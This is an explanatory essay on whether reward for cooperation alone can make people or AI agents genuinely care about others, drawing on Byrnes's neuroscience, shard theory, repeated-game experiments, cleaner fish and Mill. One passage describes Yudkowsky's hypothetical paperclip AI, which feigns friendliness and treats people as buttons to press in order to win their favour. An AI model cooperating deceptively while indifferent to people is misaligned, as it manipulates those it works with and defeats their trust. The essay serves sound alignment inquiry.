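# Whether rewarded cooperation alone can produce genuine care for others

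## The dispute and the terms it uses

People, animals and artificial agents often learn to help one another because they are rewarded for it. Whether this learning can also make them care about one another's welfare is disputed, and an invented case illustrates most of the dispute. Ana and Ben each hold one end of a rope attached to a food tray, and they get food only if both pull. On some days Ben is upset and won't pull. Ana learns by trial and error that if she sits with him and speaks kindly, he will pull and they both eat. After some months she comforts him quickly and well. The question is whether she now cares about him.

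Watching Ana comfort Ben doesn't reveal why she does it. She may want him to feel better because she needs him calm to get the food, or she may simply want him to feel better, in which case she would sit with him even with no tray in sight. *Altruism*, in the psychology magazine In-Mind, raises the general question of which benefit was the goal when help benefits both the person in need and the helper. The dispute here is whether the food could have led Ana from wanting Ben calm for the sake of a meal to wanting it for his sake, without any contribution from a reward that responds to his feelings.

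Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, thinks rewarded cooperation alone cannot produce genuine care for others. He holds that lasting care needs an innate reward tied to how other people seem to feel. His interest is partly practical. As he explains in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), somebody may one day build an AI that learns much as a brain does, and it would then be useful to know how people come to care about each other's welfare. Most of the question, though, is about learning and motives in general, and the answer depends on what is meant by a few words that people use loosely.

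### Reward, value and credit

In everyday speech, the food is Ana's reward. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) uses the word for a brain signal that strengthens the thoughts and actions leading to it. Cheese is not a reward in this sense, but eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse. The same food can therefore produce a strong signal before a meal and hardly any after it. A thought alone can also trigger reward. In Byrnes's example, someone suddenly realises that a puzzling remark an important person made an hour ago was a compliment, and the reward comes at the moment of realisation. Negative reward is called punishment.

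An innate reward, such as relief from pain or eating when hungry, is one whose trigger comes from the genome or, in a machine, from the programmer. Byrnes thinks humans probably have dozens of circuits that issue such rewards. He calls these circuits innate drives; other authors speak of primary rewards. Ana has learned to like everything else she finds good. The learned value of a situation is how good it seems to her because of the rewards that followed it in the past. For example, Ben's calm face meant nothing in particular to her before she knew him, but it now regularly comes just before food, and seeing it pleases her.

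Credit assignment, the process that determines which earlier thoughts, actions or situations grow stronger after a reward, links the food to the face. This process can credit the wrong thing. When the tray moves, Ana has just comforted Ben, but she may also have been humming, and it takes repetition to separate the two. Byrnes defines a desire as a learned concept that was active immediately before a reward and that now seems good as an end in itself. By that definition, Ana could easily acquire a desire for Ben's calm. But Byrnes adds that a desire lasts only while it captures a real and persistent pattern in the rewards. Brains keep learning throughout life, which is called continual learning, whereas many artificial systems finish training before anyone uses them. If the food stops following Ben's calm, Ana's brain can revise what it has learned. The disagreement is therefore more about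 what would keep Ana wanting Ben's calm than about whether she could come to want it.

Byrnes ties this vocabulary to anatomy. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (2022, revised 2026), he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain, chiefly the cortex and striatum along with the hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. Its output is useless early in life and becomes useful through experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, runs on rules that the genome specifies, including the rules for issuing reward. Human and squirrel cortex may learn in broadly the same way, but different rewards train squirrels to bury nuts and people to seek status. The Steering Subsystem has simple senses of its own but no direct access to learned concepts such as debt or popularity.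 In Byrnes's view, all motivation ultimately comes from it. An essay in Asterisk that is sympathetic to the theory cites a 2023 study of the mouse brain by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found a disproportionate number of distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if the elaborate innate rules are located there, but the support is indirect, and the essay's author grants that the theory is far from validated in its details.

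### Care and its neighbours

Instrumental cooperation is helping because the helper expects it to bring something else, as when Ana comforts Ben because she expects food to follow. Terminal care is wanting another to fare well for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism* draws this contrast more exactly. A desire is instrumental if reasoning from a prior desire and a belief produces or sustains it. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes that the best place for one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. An ultimate desire is one that no such reasoning produces or sustains.

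This definition does not mention reward, so even if all of Ana's motives trace back to signals in her own brain, it does not follow that they are all selfish. An old argument that they must be selfish models every desire on hunger: people want food for the satisfaction it gives them, so they must want other people's happiness for the same reason. Richard Kraut, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism*, replies with the example of a parent who takes steps so that the children will prosper long after the parent has died. The parent wants the children to prosper, despite knowing that he or she will not be there to enjoy it and cannot be confident that the plan will work. Reward may well explain how a brain came to have such a wish, but that does not make reward the object of the wish.

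Some philosophers think that the origin of a desire matters. Piccinini and Schulz (2019, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) note that reward learning is ancient (sea slugs have it) and argue that it evolved for the learner's own benefit. If Ana acquired her concern for Ben through reward, that concern would therefore be tainted by egoism, even if it were now an ultimate desire. They still count it as altruism, but call it "non-classical" and reserve "classical" for concern with another source, such as an innate disposition to benefit unrelated members of one's group. On their view, one can accept that the food made Ana care and still dispute how much credit she deserves. Terminal care is defined by what she wants and what that desire now depends on, so a history of reward does not rule it out.

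Cooperation is a word for conduct. Ana and Ben cooperate whenever they pull the rope together, and two people who loathe each other could do it for years. "Altruism" gives more trouble, since some authors use it for conduct and others for motives:

- Biologists call behaviour altruistic if it lowers an organism's own fitness, roughly its number of descendants, and raises another's. No mind is necessary for that.
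- In experimental economics and evolutionary anthropology the word can mean acting on a preference for helping others at some cost to oneself, and the preference may itself be instrumental.
- Philosophers mostly mean helping someone for that person's sake.

Kraut distinguishes two philosophical senses of altruism: a strong sense, in which the helper expects to lose something by the act, and a weak one, in which the other person's good is at least part of the motive. A man too ill to use his theatre ticket gives up nothing by ringing the box office so that someone else can have it, but his motive may be purely altruistic. Motives can also be mixed. A driver who slows down near playing children may be worried about both their safety and prosecution. Ana too could comfort Ben both for his sake and to get supper, so proof that she wants the food would not be proof that she doesn't care about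 him.

Compassion is narrower than care because it is a response to suffering, while someone who cares about Ben is also glad when he thrives. Compassion also takes more than noticing that he suffers. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 13. Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes describes transient empathetic simulations, in which a person briefly and involuntarily models what someone else feels. He stresses that these play a part in antisocial emotions as well as kind ones. For example, seeing a rival suffer can produce a warm glow. Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, makes a similar point with a woman who is very good at putting herself in another person's shoes and uses the skill to capture and torture that person. Even if Ana only wants the food, she has to notice that Ben is upset before she can do anything about it, so her skill at reading him is poor evidence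 that she cares.

### Three kinds of kindness

Two readers, Gunnar Zarncke and Matthew Barnett, debated Byrnes in the comments under *Against empathy-by-default*. In that exchange, Byrnes divided kindness into three kinds by its source.

**Kindness from self-interest** means acting kindly because it ultimately brings rewards such as tastier food or less pain. Byrnes associates it with flattery and sucking up, and says that everyone is right to distrust it because such a person will turn on you as soon as the situation changes. If Ana were kind to Ben only for this reason, she would stop once the tray moved without him.

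**Kindness from an innate social reward.** In this case, an innate drive makes kindness directly rewarding. For example, another person's happiness may be rewarding in itself. A change in the food supply doesn't remove that reward, so Ana still has a motive to sit with Ben.

One proposed kind of kindness is **self-interest that over-generalised**. Ana learned to comfort Ben to get food, and the habit spread, so she now comforts him even when she gains nothing. Byrnes includes this kind but rejects it, arguing that adults learn to tell situations apart and readily drop other habits that have stopped making sense.

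Neither of his correspondents quite accepted the classification. Zarncke said that people are right to expect good from kindness, because it goes on bringing good results in nearly all environments. He was not claiming that they carry it over by mistake, and he said that innate social instincts help to start the process. Barnett argues that people in well-functioning societies learn that hurting others does not serve their own interests, and then internalise the lesson as a moral principle, which holds even when circumstances suddenly change.

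Byrnes's kinds also don't correspond exactly to terminal care. Kindness from an innate social reward covers at least two things that he later separated in *Social drives 1*. Sympathy Reward is innate reward when a friend seems happy, and punishment when a friend seems to suffer. It concerns Ben's welfare fairly directly. Approval Reward is innate reward when people we like or admire seem to think well of us. If Approval Reward were all that moved Ana, she would comfort Ben to win his good opinion, or that of whoever was watching. She would be far more dependable than if she comforted him for food, but his welfare could still be a means for her. An over-generalised habit, if there is such a thing, might also fall short of terminal care, because a person can keep performing a kind routine with no wish behind it.

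### What "alone" can mean

Whether rewarded cooperation alone can produce care depends on which rewards Ana is assumed to have. The possible rewards can be ordered by how much information about Ben their triggers use.

Non-social rewards, such as food, warmth and relief from pain, are at the bottom. What happens in Ana's own body triggers these rewards, so Ben matters only through his effects on it.

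Crude social cues, such as a smile, a laugh or a friendly touch, come next. A genome can plausibly build in a detector for these, as it can for a scuttling spider, because simple patterns of sight, sound or touch are enough to identify them. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes notes that rats will free a restrained rat if they are on friendly terms with it, and that the explanation might be no deeper than an innate reward for hearing a happy squeak. If smiles reward Ana, she has a motive to make Ben smile, but a forced smile might reward her almost as well as a real one.

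A reward computed from another person's simulated feelings is at the top. Ana's own involuntary impression of how Ben feels triggers it, so a smile that she knew was false would bring her little pleasure. This is much harder to build than a smile detector. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), the preprint version of the proposal, explains that a brain learns its understanding of the world as a large unlabelled data structure, so innate circuitry needs some way to find the entry that means "Ben is miserable". Byrnes has a candidate circuit, which he describes as speculative and oversimplified at best.

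He places human compassion at the top of the scale and denies that the bottom can produce lasting care. Beren Millidge starts from the bottom in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023). He argues that even an agent with purely selfish innate rewards can come to value another's good fortune, because the states "I am happy" and "Ben is happy" are similar enough that value learned for one spreads to the other. Evolution can then extend or restrict the effect. Barnett is also near the bottom, since he derives most of morality from what serves people's largely selfish aims, though he counts family and friends among those aims. Zarncke is higher up, since he thinks rewarding smiles and infant-care instincts, among other things, may be necessary.

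Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner put forward, explains human values as learned influences on decisions ("shards") that grow out of past rewards. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the AI research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of a person whose reward centre activates at the sight of a friend's smile. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit or to tell a joke, and a "friendship-shard" forms that draws the person back to the friend. The smile is rewarding before any of this learning happens, so something in the brain must already detect smiles and turn them into reward. Pope and Turner therefore rely on a social reward, though a simpler one than Byrnes's, which puts the example in the middle of the scale rather than at the opposite end from Byrnes.

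The word "alone" might also exclude special features of the learner. Byrnes accepts that value can spill over briefly from one's own pleasures to another person's, but expects further learning to correct the error promptly unless some evolved mechanism blocks the correction. If human brains have such a mechanism, food could leave Ana with a lasting concern for Ben even though none of her innate rewards was social. Her concern would then result from both the food and a peculiarity in how she learns.

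## What reward for cooperation teaches an agent that plans ahead

An agent that wants nothing but food can have good reason to treat another agent well for years. Economists usually show this with the prisoner's dilemma, a game for two players. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ana and Ben's tray becomes a prisoner's dilemma if one person can drag it in alone by working to exhaustion. Every morning, each of them decides whether to pull hard or slack. If both pull hard, each gains 3 units, counting food minus effort. If Ana slacks while Ben pulls hard, she gains 5 and he gains 0. If both slack, hardly any food arrives and each gains 1.

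In the usual notation, T = 5 (the "temptation") is the payoff from defecting while the other player cooperates, R = 3 is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P = 1 is the payoff from mutual defection, and S = 0 is the payoff from cooperating while the other player defects. On any single day, Ana gets more by slacking, whether Ben pulls (5 instead of 3) or not (1 instead of 0).

### When pulling is the selfish choice

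Repetition changes this. Let δ (delta) be the probability that there will be another day after this one. The algebra is the same if δ instead measures patience, so that a unit of food tomorrow is worth δ units today. Suppose also that Ben pulls until Ana slacks once, and then never pulls again. Game theorists call this strategy Grim.

If Ana pulls every day, she can expect

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

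If she slacks today, she gets T. Ben then stops pulling, so the best she can do is slack as well and get P on every later day. That gives her

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Pulling is therefore at least as good as slacking when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying by 1 − δ and collecting terms gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

So Ana should pull if the chance of another day is at least 50%, even though she gives no weight to Ben's supper. If δ is 0.75, she can expect 12 units from pulling and 8 from slacking. If δ is 0.25, she can expect 4 from pulling and about 5.3 from slacking. Planning to slack later doesn't help her, because as long as both have pulled so far, she faces the same choice every morning. The same calculation applies to comforting Ben when he is upset, because it takes a little of her time and keeps him pulling.

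### Changing one condition at a time

Now keep δ at 0.75 where it applies, and keep Ana as she is, a good planner who wants only food.

Suppose Ana and Ben both know that the tray will disappear after ten days. Ana slacks on day ten because Ben can't respond by refusing to pull the next day. If Ben automatically retaliates but never slacks first, she still pulls on day nine, because slacking then would gain her 2 units and lose her 4 the next day. But if Ben plans as well as she does, he will slack on day ten whatever Ana does on day nine. Neither of them then has a reason to pull on day nine, and the same reasoning applies to day eight and each day before it. If both plan perfectly and each knows that the other does, they slack from the first day.

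Or suppose that Ana works with a new stranger every day. The stranger can't retaliate if she slacks, but other people may be watching, and they refuse to pull with anyone they have seen slack. If somebody always watches, her position is the same as it was with Ben. If somebody watches only some of the time, she slacks whenever the chance of being seen is below one in three. This is because slacking gains her 2 units today, but if she is seen, she loses 2 units on every later day. At δ = 0.75 she can expect three later days, for a total loss of 6. If nobody ever watches and the strangers don't talk, she slacks every day.

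In the last case, she is back with Ben, but he can no longer retaliate. If a foreman makes him pull no matter what she does, she slacks and gets 5 units a day instead of 3. If he has hurt his back and can't pull at all, she would get 0 for pulling alone and 1 for slacking, so she slacks again. Her months of kindness to him, and the food that followed, make no difference to either calculation.

An Ana who instead counts every unit Ben gains as one of her own pulls on the last day, because 3 + 3 is more than 5 + 0. She also pulls when his back is hurt, because 0 + 5 is more than 1 + 1. But while Ben can retaliate and the tray keeps coming, she and the Ana who wants only food act the same way and get the same food, so the food can't favour one motive over the other.

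### Students and dice

Real people are not perfect planners, but with money at stake they respond to most of these conditions in the direction expected from the algebra. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó (2005) had 390 UCLA undergraduates play prisoner's dilemmas anonymously, never meeting the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a roll of a four-sided die after each round decided whether the game continued, and the chance of another round was 0, 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, the students knew that a game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, which are the average lengths of the dice games. Dal Bó could therefore separate the effect of possible future rounds from the effect of a game's length.

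After three games to get used to the rules, students cooperated 9% of the time in one-off dice games, 27% of the time if the chance of another round was 1/2, and 38% if it was 3/4. The effect of a known ending is clearest round by round:

| Round | Students who knew there were four rounds | Students with a 3/4 chance of another round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% cooperated | 46% cooperated |
| 2 | 22% | 41% |
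| 3 | 19% | 39% |
| 4 | 11% | 35% |

In the last of four announced rounds, students cooperated about as rarely as in a one-off game. Dal Bó also used two sets of payoffs, which were identical except that two of the payoffs differed by ten points, worth five cents. By the formula above, mutual cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.54 under the first set and 0.45 under the second, so a δ of 0.5 is high enough only under the second. At that δ, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds under the first set and 19% under the second.

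Most choices were defections even in the conditions that favoured cooperation. The formula only gives the conditions under which cooperation can be a selfish choice, and it assumes that Ana knows what Ben will do. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette, 2016) discusses a stricter test for players who are unsure of their partners. If Ana thinks Ben is equally likely to play Grim or always slack, δ must be at least 0.6 for cooperation to be in her interest.

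They also pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. For one set of payoffs, they estimated that raising the chance of another round from about 0.1 to about 0.9 would increase cooperation in the opening round by about 13 percentage points in a participant's first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Experience made people more sensitive to whether cooperation was likely to be rewarded. If rewarded cooperation readily turned into concern for the partner, experience might have made them less sensitive to it. But these were short games between strangers at terminals, with a new game every few minutes, and people rarely grow fond of each other under those conditions.

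Experiments on motives also suggest that people cooperate in repeated games largely out of self-interest. Dal Bó and Fréchette report work by Dreber and colleagues, who compared cooperation with giving in the dictator game, where one person decides how much money to share. Generous givers cooperated more than others in repeated games where cooperation could not raise their own earnings, but not in games where it could. Most players said their main aim was to earn the most points in the long run. Reuben and Suetens had players choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. Players were more willing to defect in the last round, and few returned a partner's cooperation there. These experiments do seem to show some concern for others, or at least some generosity, but mainly where cooperation no longer serves self-interest.

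Taking away a partner's power to retaliate can also greatly reduce cooperation. Dal Bó cites an experiment by Duffy and Ochs with a 0.9 chance of another round. People who kept the same partner cooperated 55% of the time, while those randomly given a new partner after each round did so 6% of the time. But in *Cooperation among strangers under the shadow of the future*, Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found that anonymous players could still sustain cooperation, and that some ways of monitoring and punishing one another raised it significantly.

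### Fish with an audience

Cooperation can change with incentives even in animals that probably plan much less. Cleaner wrasse (*Labroides dimidiatus*) are small reef fish that eat parasites off the skin of other fish, known as clients. They would rather eat the client's mucus, which counts as cheating. Most clients don't eat fish, so they can't cheat a cleaner in return, but they can go elsewhere. Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter (2006), in *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, first tested whether clients notice how cleaners treat others. They let a client watch two cleaners, one feeding from a model fish and one mostly ignoring its model. In two runs with 14 clients each, the clients spent significantly more than half their time near the one that was feeding.

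For the main experiment, the experimenters replaced the clients with plates. Each plate carried fish flakes and prawn, which cleaners prefer, so eating flakes stood for honest cleaning and eating prawn for cheating. The experimenters pulled a plate away as soon as the fish ate prawn from it. With 12 of the cleaners, they presented two plates and pulled both away if the fish ate prawn from the first, as though the second were a client that had seen the cheating and left. With 12 others, cheating on one plate had no effect on the other. After training and six practice rounds, they scored 20 rounds. Cleaners that could lose the second plate by cheating on the first ate only flakes from the first plate in a median of 7 rounds out of 20, against 1.5 in the other group.

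The fish were far from perfect, since they would have earned the most food by always leaving the prawn on the first plate. But a plate has no welfare, so the fish can't have learned to care about it, and their restraint depended on the consequences of cheating for themselves. Bshary and Grutter think such restraint needs only fairly simple cognition. A cleaner meets clients more than 2,000 times a day, so it has many chances to link its conduct with the food that follows.

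### The same conduct from different motives

People do have feelings for those they cooperate with, and Robert Trivers (1971), in *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, explained how natural selection could have produced them. Helping an unrelated individual can leave the helper with more descendants if the help requires only a small sacrifice, is worth a lot to the recipient and is later returned, provided that helpers can cut off those who never return it. Trivers argued that human emotions regulate this exchange. Lecture notes by the psychologist Steven Pinker, *Emotions about People, Part 1*, match the emotions to moves in the repeated game. Liking someone leads a person to cooperate first, gratitude leads them to return help, and anger leads them to punish or avoid a cheat. Guilt leads a cheat to make amends. Sympathy directs help to those in greatest need, for whom a small sacrifice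 does the most good and earns the most gratitude.

If this is right, sympathy evolved because it brought help in return, but a sympathetic person doesn't have to be thinking about what they will get back. Over evolutionary time, then, rewarded cooperation did produce genuine care. But natural selection did this by favouring genes in Ana's ancestors that build certain feelings, and it doesn't follow that several months of food would build the same feelings in somebody born without them. Byrnes can accept Trivers's whole account, because it explains why a genome would contain an innate social reward. Trivers also expected selection to favour people who fake sympathy and guilt, since a convincing imitation can bring the same benefits.

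In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by putting one's own brain into a similar state, and "sympathy" for smiling when the other smiles and hurting when the other hurts. He suggests that evolution took the short step from empathy to sympathy because the machinery was already there and sympathy was so widely useful. A specific urge to feed one's allies, as vampire bats feed each other blood, would secure some favours. But someone who winces whenever a friend winces will avoid angering friends in all sorts of situations, including new ones.

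Other minds could cooperate without coming to care about their partners. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that wants only paperclips but is too weak to get them without human help. It predicts how people will react, acts to win their favour, and may even display a smile. It sees people as "just machines with pressable buttons". Aliens without sympathy might likewise keep a treaty because they had calculated the reprisals for breaking it. In the comments, Yudkowsky adds that such aliens could well evolve an instinct to keep promises. Dependable conduct would therefore not prove that they cared about anyone, even if they stayed dependable when they had a chance to cheat.

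The paperclip example proves that successful cooperation doesn't require care, but it leaves open whether an agent that learns from reward would come to care. Yudkowsky fixes the paperclip agent's goal in advance, just as the algebra above fixes Ana's. But Ana's wants come from learning and can change as she learns, so the example doesn't predict what happens to her.

In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute responds to people who expect an AI to become kind if it grows up among other agents that reward it for playing nicely. They think a young mind may have few other ways to succeed in such company, but Soares thinks it has many. He argues that human niceness grew out of particular facts about ancestral life and about brains made of slow neurons on a tight energy budget. In his view, a mind with a different history would probably solve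 the same social problems with something that people would not recognise as nice. One reader suggested "Niceness is contingent" as a better title, since kind behaviour turns up often and reliably in nature, and the correction seems fair. Soares gives good reason to doubt that social training guarantees kindness, but listing other possible outcomes doesn't show how likely each one is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, considers it plausible that AI will be at least somewhat nice, as people are somewhat nice to animals. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* describes the dispute as unresolved.

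In a 2025 discussion, Byrnes wrote that cooperation does not require friendship or compassion, because an agent can work out the costs and benefits, including the effects on its reputation. He would still consider a future without these feelings bad, however well everyone cooperated.

### If institutions make harm unprofitable

Barnett replies that self-interest can produce a great deal of cooperation. If theft is illegal and the usual way to get money is a job, people earn their living by doing things that others will pay for. In prosperous societies at peace, he argues, even a psychopath seldom gains by hurting people. He thinks this depends on penalties, since a city that never penalised shoplifting would impose large costs on everyone.

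In the tray example, a fine that is always collected can make pulling Ana's better choice whatever Ben does. With a fine of 2 units for slacking, she gets 3 for pulling and 5 − 2 = 3 for slacking when Ben pulls. When he doesn't, she gets 0 for pulling and 1 − 2 = −1 for slacking. A fine slightly above 2 therefore makes pulling strictly better, even on the last day, among strangers, under the foreman or when Ben's back is hurt. If inspectors catch her only half the time, the fine has to be twice as large. In *Cooperation in Large Societies* (2022), a survey of such models that includes legal enforcement, Alexander Wolitzky stresses that the scope for cooperation depends on what people can find out and on which rewards and punishments are feasible. Here, someone must be able to see Ana slack and have the power to collect the fine.

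The fine may be enough for anyone who only wants Ben to get his supper, and it works even on people whose motives nobody can inspect. But it changes Ana's payoffs without changing what she wants, so if it is repealed, she will slack the next time it suits her. Barnett makes a different claim, that people come to internalise such rules as moral principles. Because that claim is about motives, testing it requires studying people who no longer face the fine.

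## How a useful thing can come to be wanted for itself

Barnett's claim about internalised rules is a version of the old idea that people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it only for what it brought them. If that happens with rules, it could also happen with Ana's wish for Ben to be calm.

### Money, virtue and habit

John Stuart Mill used this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1863) to answer an objection. He held that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end, and his evidence was that people desire nothing else as an end. But people clearly desire virtue too, and some love it without asking what it will bring them. Mill answered that people at first want virtue only because it tends to bring pleasure and, above all, to protect against pain. They come to associate it with these benefits, and may then want it for itself as intensely as they want anything else.

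Mill's main example was money. Apart from what it will buy, a coin is originally worth no more to anyone than a shiny pebble. Yet many people want to have money more than they want to spend it, and Mill observed that this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things money buys are fading. If they still wanted money only for what it buys, the desire for it should fade too. He thought the love of power and fame grows in the same way, but these are less clear examples because, as he admitted, each seems to bring some immediate pleasure. Ben's company may, like fame, be immediately pleasant. If Ana likes having a cheerful person beside her, food alone would not explain her growing fondness for his cheerfulness.

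Mill also described how habit can sustain a purpose after the original reason for it is gone. The will starts as "the child of desire", but habit can come to govern it instead. A person of settled virtue then does the right thing without thinking of any pleasure in it, even when it brings more pain than pleasure. People keep up pointless and harmful habits in the same way, sometimes against their own considered preference. Ana could therefore end up sitting beside Ben every morning purely out of habit, which would not yet be terminal care.

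G. E. Moore argued in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), that Mill could not consistently say both that people desire money in itself and that they desire only pleasure. Mill had tried to avoid the contradiction by calling money, once people love it for itself, a part of their happiness, but a coin can hardly be part of a feeling such as pleasure. Moore's objection damages Mill's theory of what is good but not his psychology. If anything, it helps the case for Ana, because someone who really wants money itself, and not a feeling, has acquired a new end.

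Charles Darwin gave a similar account of helping in *The Descent of Man* (1871, revised 1874). He was trying to explain how brave and sympathetic people could become common within a tribe when those most willing to die for others often left no children. He suggested that as people's foresight improved, each would learn that those who help others usually get help in return. A man might acquire the habit of helping from this "low motive", and the habit would strengthen his sympathy.

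That sounds like Ana, except that Darwin's helper had some sympathy to begin with. In his account, sympathy gives the first impulse to kind actions, and the habit of acting kindly strengthens it. The Victorian Web reproduces another passage in which he combines the hope of return, the effect of habit and natural selection, which increases sympathy because communities with many sympathetic members raise the most offspring. Darwin also considered praise and blame a much more powerful stimulus than returned favours, and he traced people's sensitivity to them back to the instinct of sympathy. According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, he contrasted his view with Mill's, which seemed to him to derive ethics from the association of ideas rather than from animal instinct. Darwin's account therefore supports the claim that rewarded helping can enlarge concern, but not that it can create concern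 where there was none.

Gordon Allport, an American psychologist of personality, went further in 1937. He argued that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, which he called the functional autonomy of motives. A craftsman may still take great pains over his work when his income no longer depends on it, and a retired sailor may long for the sea. Allport also described a mother who never wanted her child and at first looks after it only because she fears the neighbours or the law, or hopes for support in old age. These motives keep her looking after the child until she comes to love it, and then she forgets them.

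This is the historical example closest to Ana and Ben. But if a mother finds it innately rewarding when her baby smiles, clings and falls asleep on her shoulder, those rewards could have produced the love once fear of the neighbours had kept her with the baby. The case doesn't separate that explanation from Allport's. He also had little explanation for why some useful activities become ends while others, such as queueing or filling in tax forms, almost never do.

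### A forecast of food or a wish for Ben

Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton set out in 1988, shows how value can pass from an outcome to the steps before it. It is a standard method in machine learning and a leading account of what dopamine does in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues found that dopamine neurons in monkeys fired at first when juice arrived, but after training they fired at the signal that came before it.

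Suppose that Ana's mornings always run through the same chain: Ben is upset, Ben has recovered, the task succeeds, and food arrives. The food produces a reward of 1, and nothing else in the chain produces any. Ana discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, written γ (gamma). She begins with a learned value of 0 for every situation. Each time she moves from one situation to the next, her brain computes an error:

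error = reward + γ × (value of the next situation) − (value of the present one).

It then raises or lowers the value of the present situation by some fraction of the error. With a fraction of one half, her values develop like this:

| Meals so far | Ben upset | Ben recovered | Task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
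| Many | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The step just before the food gains value first, and the value spreads back one step with each meal. The values stop changing when every error is zero. At that point, "Task succeeds" is worth 1, "Ben recovered" is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and "Ben upset" is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Mathematically, the 0.9 on "Ben recovered" is a forecast of food rather than a wish for Ben to recover, since it equals the discounted food to come. But Ana doesn't have to think of food to use it. If her brain stores only the number, his recovery just seems good to her, and she may not be able to say why. She can even learn new things from it, much as she did from food. Suppose she arrives one morning expecting nothing and finds Ben already cheerful. The error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 0 = 0.81, and it strengthens whatever she did just beforehand, long before any food appears.

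The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a desire as instrumental if reasoning from another desire produces or sustains it. Ana does no such reasoning, so a desire based on the stored number would not count as instrumental. This result is odd, since the number stays at 0.9 only because food keeps coming. What she desires is still a means, though she has stopped noticing that it is useful.

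The 0.81 on "Ben upset" makes it hard to read these values as concern. Ana values finding Ben in tears much more than a morning when he is away and there is no food. She does prefer him recovered, but only by 0.09, and only because she has to wait one step longer for her meal when he is upset. If she were perfectly patient (γ = 1), both situations would be worth 1 and she would have no preference between them. The difference grows if comforting sometimes fails. If it works half the time, and failure means no food that day, "Ben upset" falls to 0.405, but this is still a difference in expected food. Someone who cared about Ben would be sorry to find him miserable even if his misery always led to dinner.

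It is also doubtful whether the value attaches to Ben's recovery. If he pulls just as well when he is only pretending to feel better, the food still comes, so Ana's rewards don't train her to distinguish pretence from real relief. The 0.9 attaches to whichever pattern in her experience best predicts that he will pull. That pattern may match his welfare closely for months, then stop matching it on the day he learns to hide his troubles.

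### Why a shard aims at juice

Pope and Turner's shard theory offers a fuller answer, because they are less interested in the stored number than in the thoughts that reward strengthens. They make three assumptions about the brain:

- The detailed wiring of the cortex starts out more or less random, so the genome cannot put a ready-made concept such as "juice" or "Ben's happiness" there.
- The brain learns to predict its own incoming signals, and in doing so builds up a model of the world.
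- Simple innate circuits issue reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts and actions that came before it.

Some readers doubted that learning plays such a strong role, since twin studies find that even political attitudes are partly heritable. But genes could affect how fast or how well a part of the brain learns without specifying what it learns. Still, a dog raised in a human family doesn't acquire human values, so the innate rewards and the learner's design must matter a good deal.

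Their main example is a baby who likes juice. Sugar on the baby's tongue triggers reward, and credit assignment strengthens whatever led up to it, which at first may be just reaching for a pouch in plain view. Once the baby's model of the world includes things out of sight, turning around to find the pouch also leads to juice and is strengthened too. Later still, the child can plan a trip to the kitchen. These separate tendencies grow into a juice-shard, an influence that makes a plan more attractive when the child's model predicts that the plan will lead to juice.

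Pope and Turner think the shard aims at juice rather than reward because the baby was thinking about a pouch and how to reach it when the reward came. Credit assignment can only strengthen thoughts that are active, and the baby had no concept of a reward signal. By the time the child is old enough to hear about dopamine, the juice-shard already exists and favors plans according to how much juice they are expected to produce. It doesn't favor a plan to stimulate the brain's reward system with an electrode, because that would produce no juice. This would also explain how adults who know that heroin would give them an enormous reward can decline to try it.

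Once an agent has felt a new reward, its old wants offer limited protection against it. In experiments that began in the 1950s, rats with electrodes in certain parts of the brain pressed a lever for stimulation until they were exhausted, ignoring food and water. This is compatible with shard theory, since the stimulation would have strengthened the pressing.

Pope and Turner explain care for children the same way they explain friendship, with an innate reward for seeing smiles. An adult who plays with a child, feeds it or finds its lost toy will often see it smile, and the reward strengthens thoughts about what the child needs. The adult comes to care about whether the child is happy, and this concern can lead to actions that no smile will follow, such as saving for the child's education. So a simple trigger can produce a desire for something much more complex than the trigger itself.

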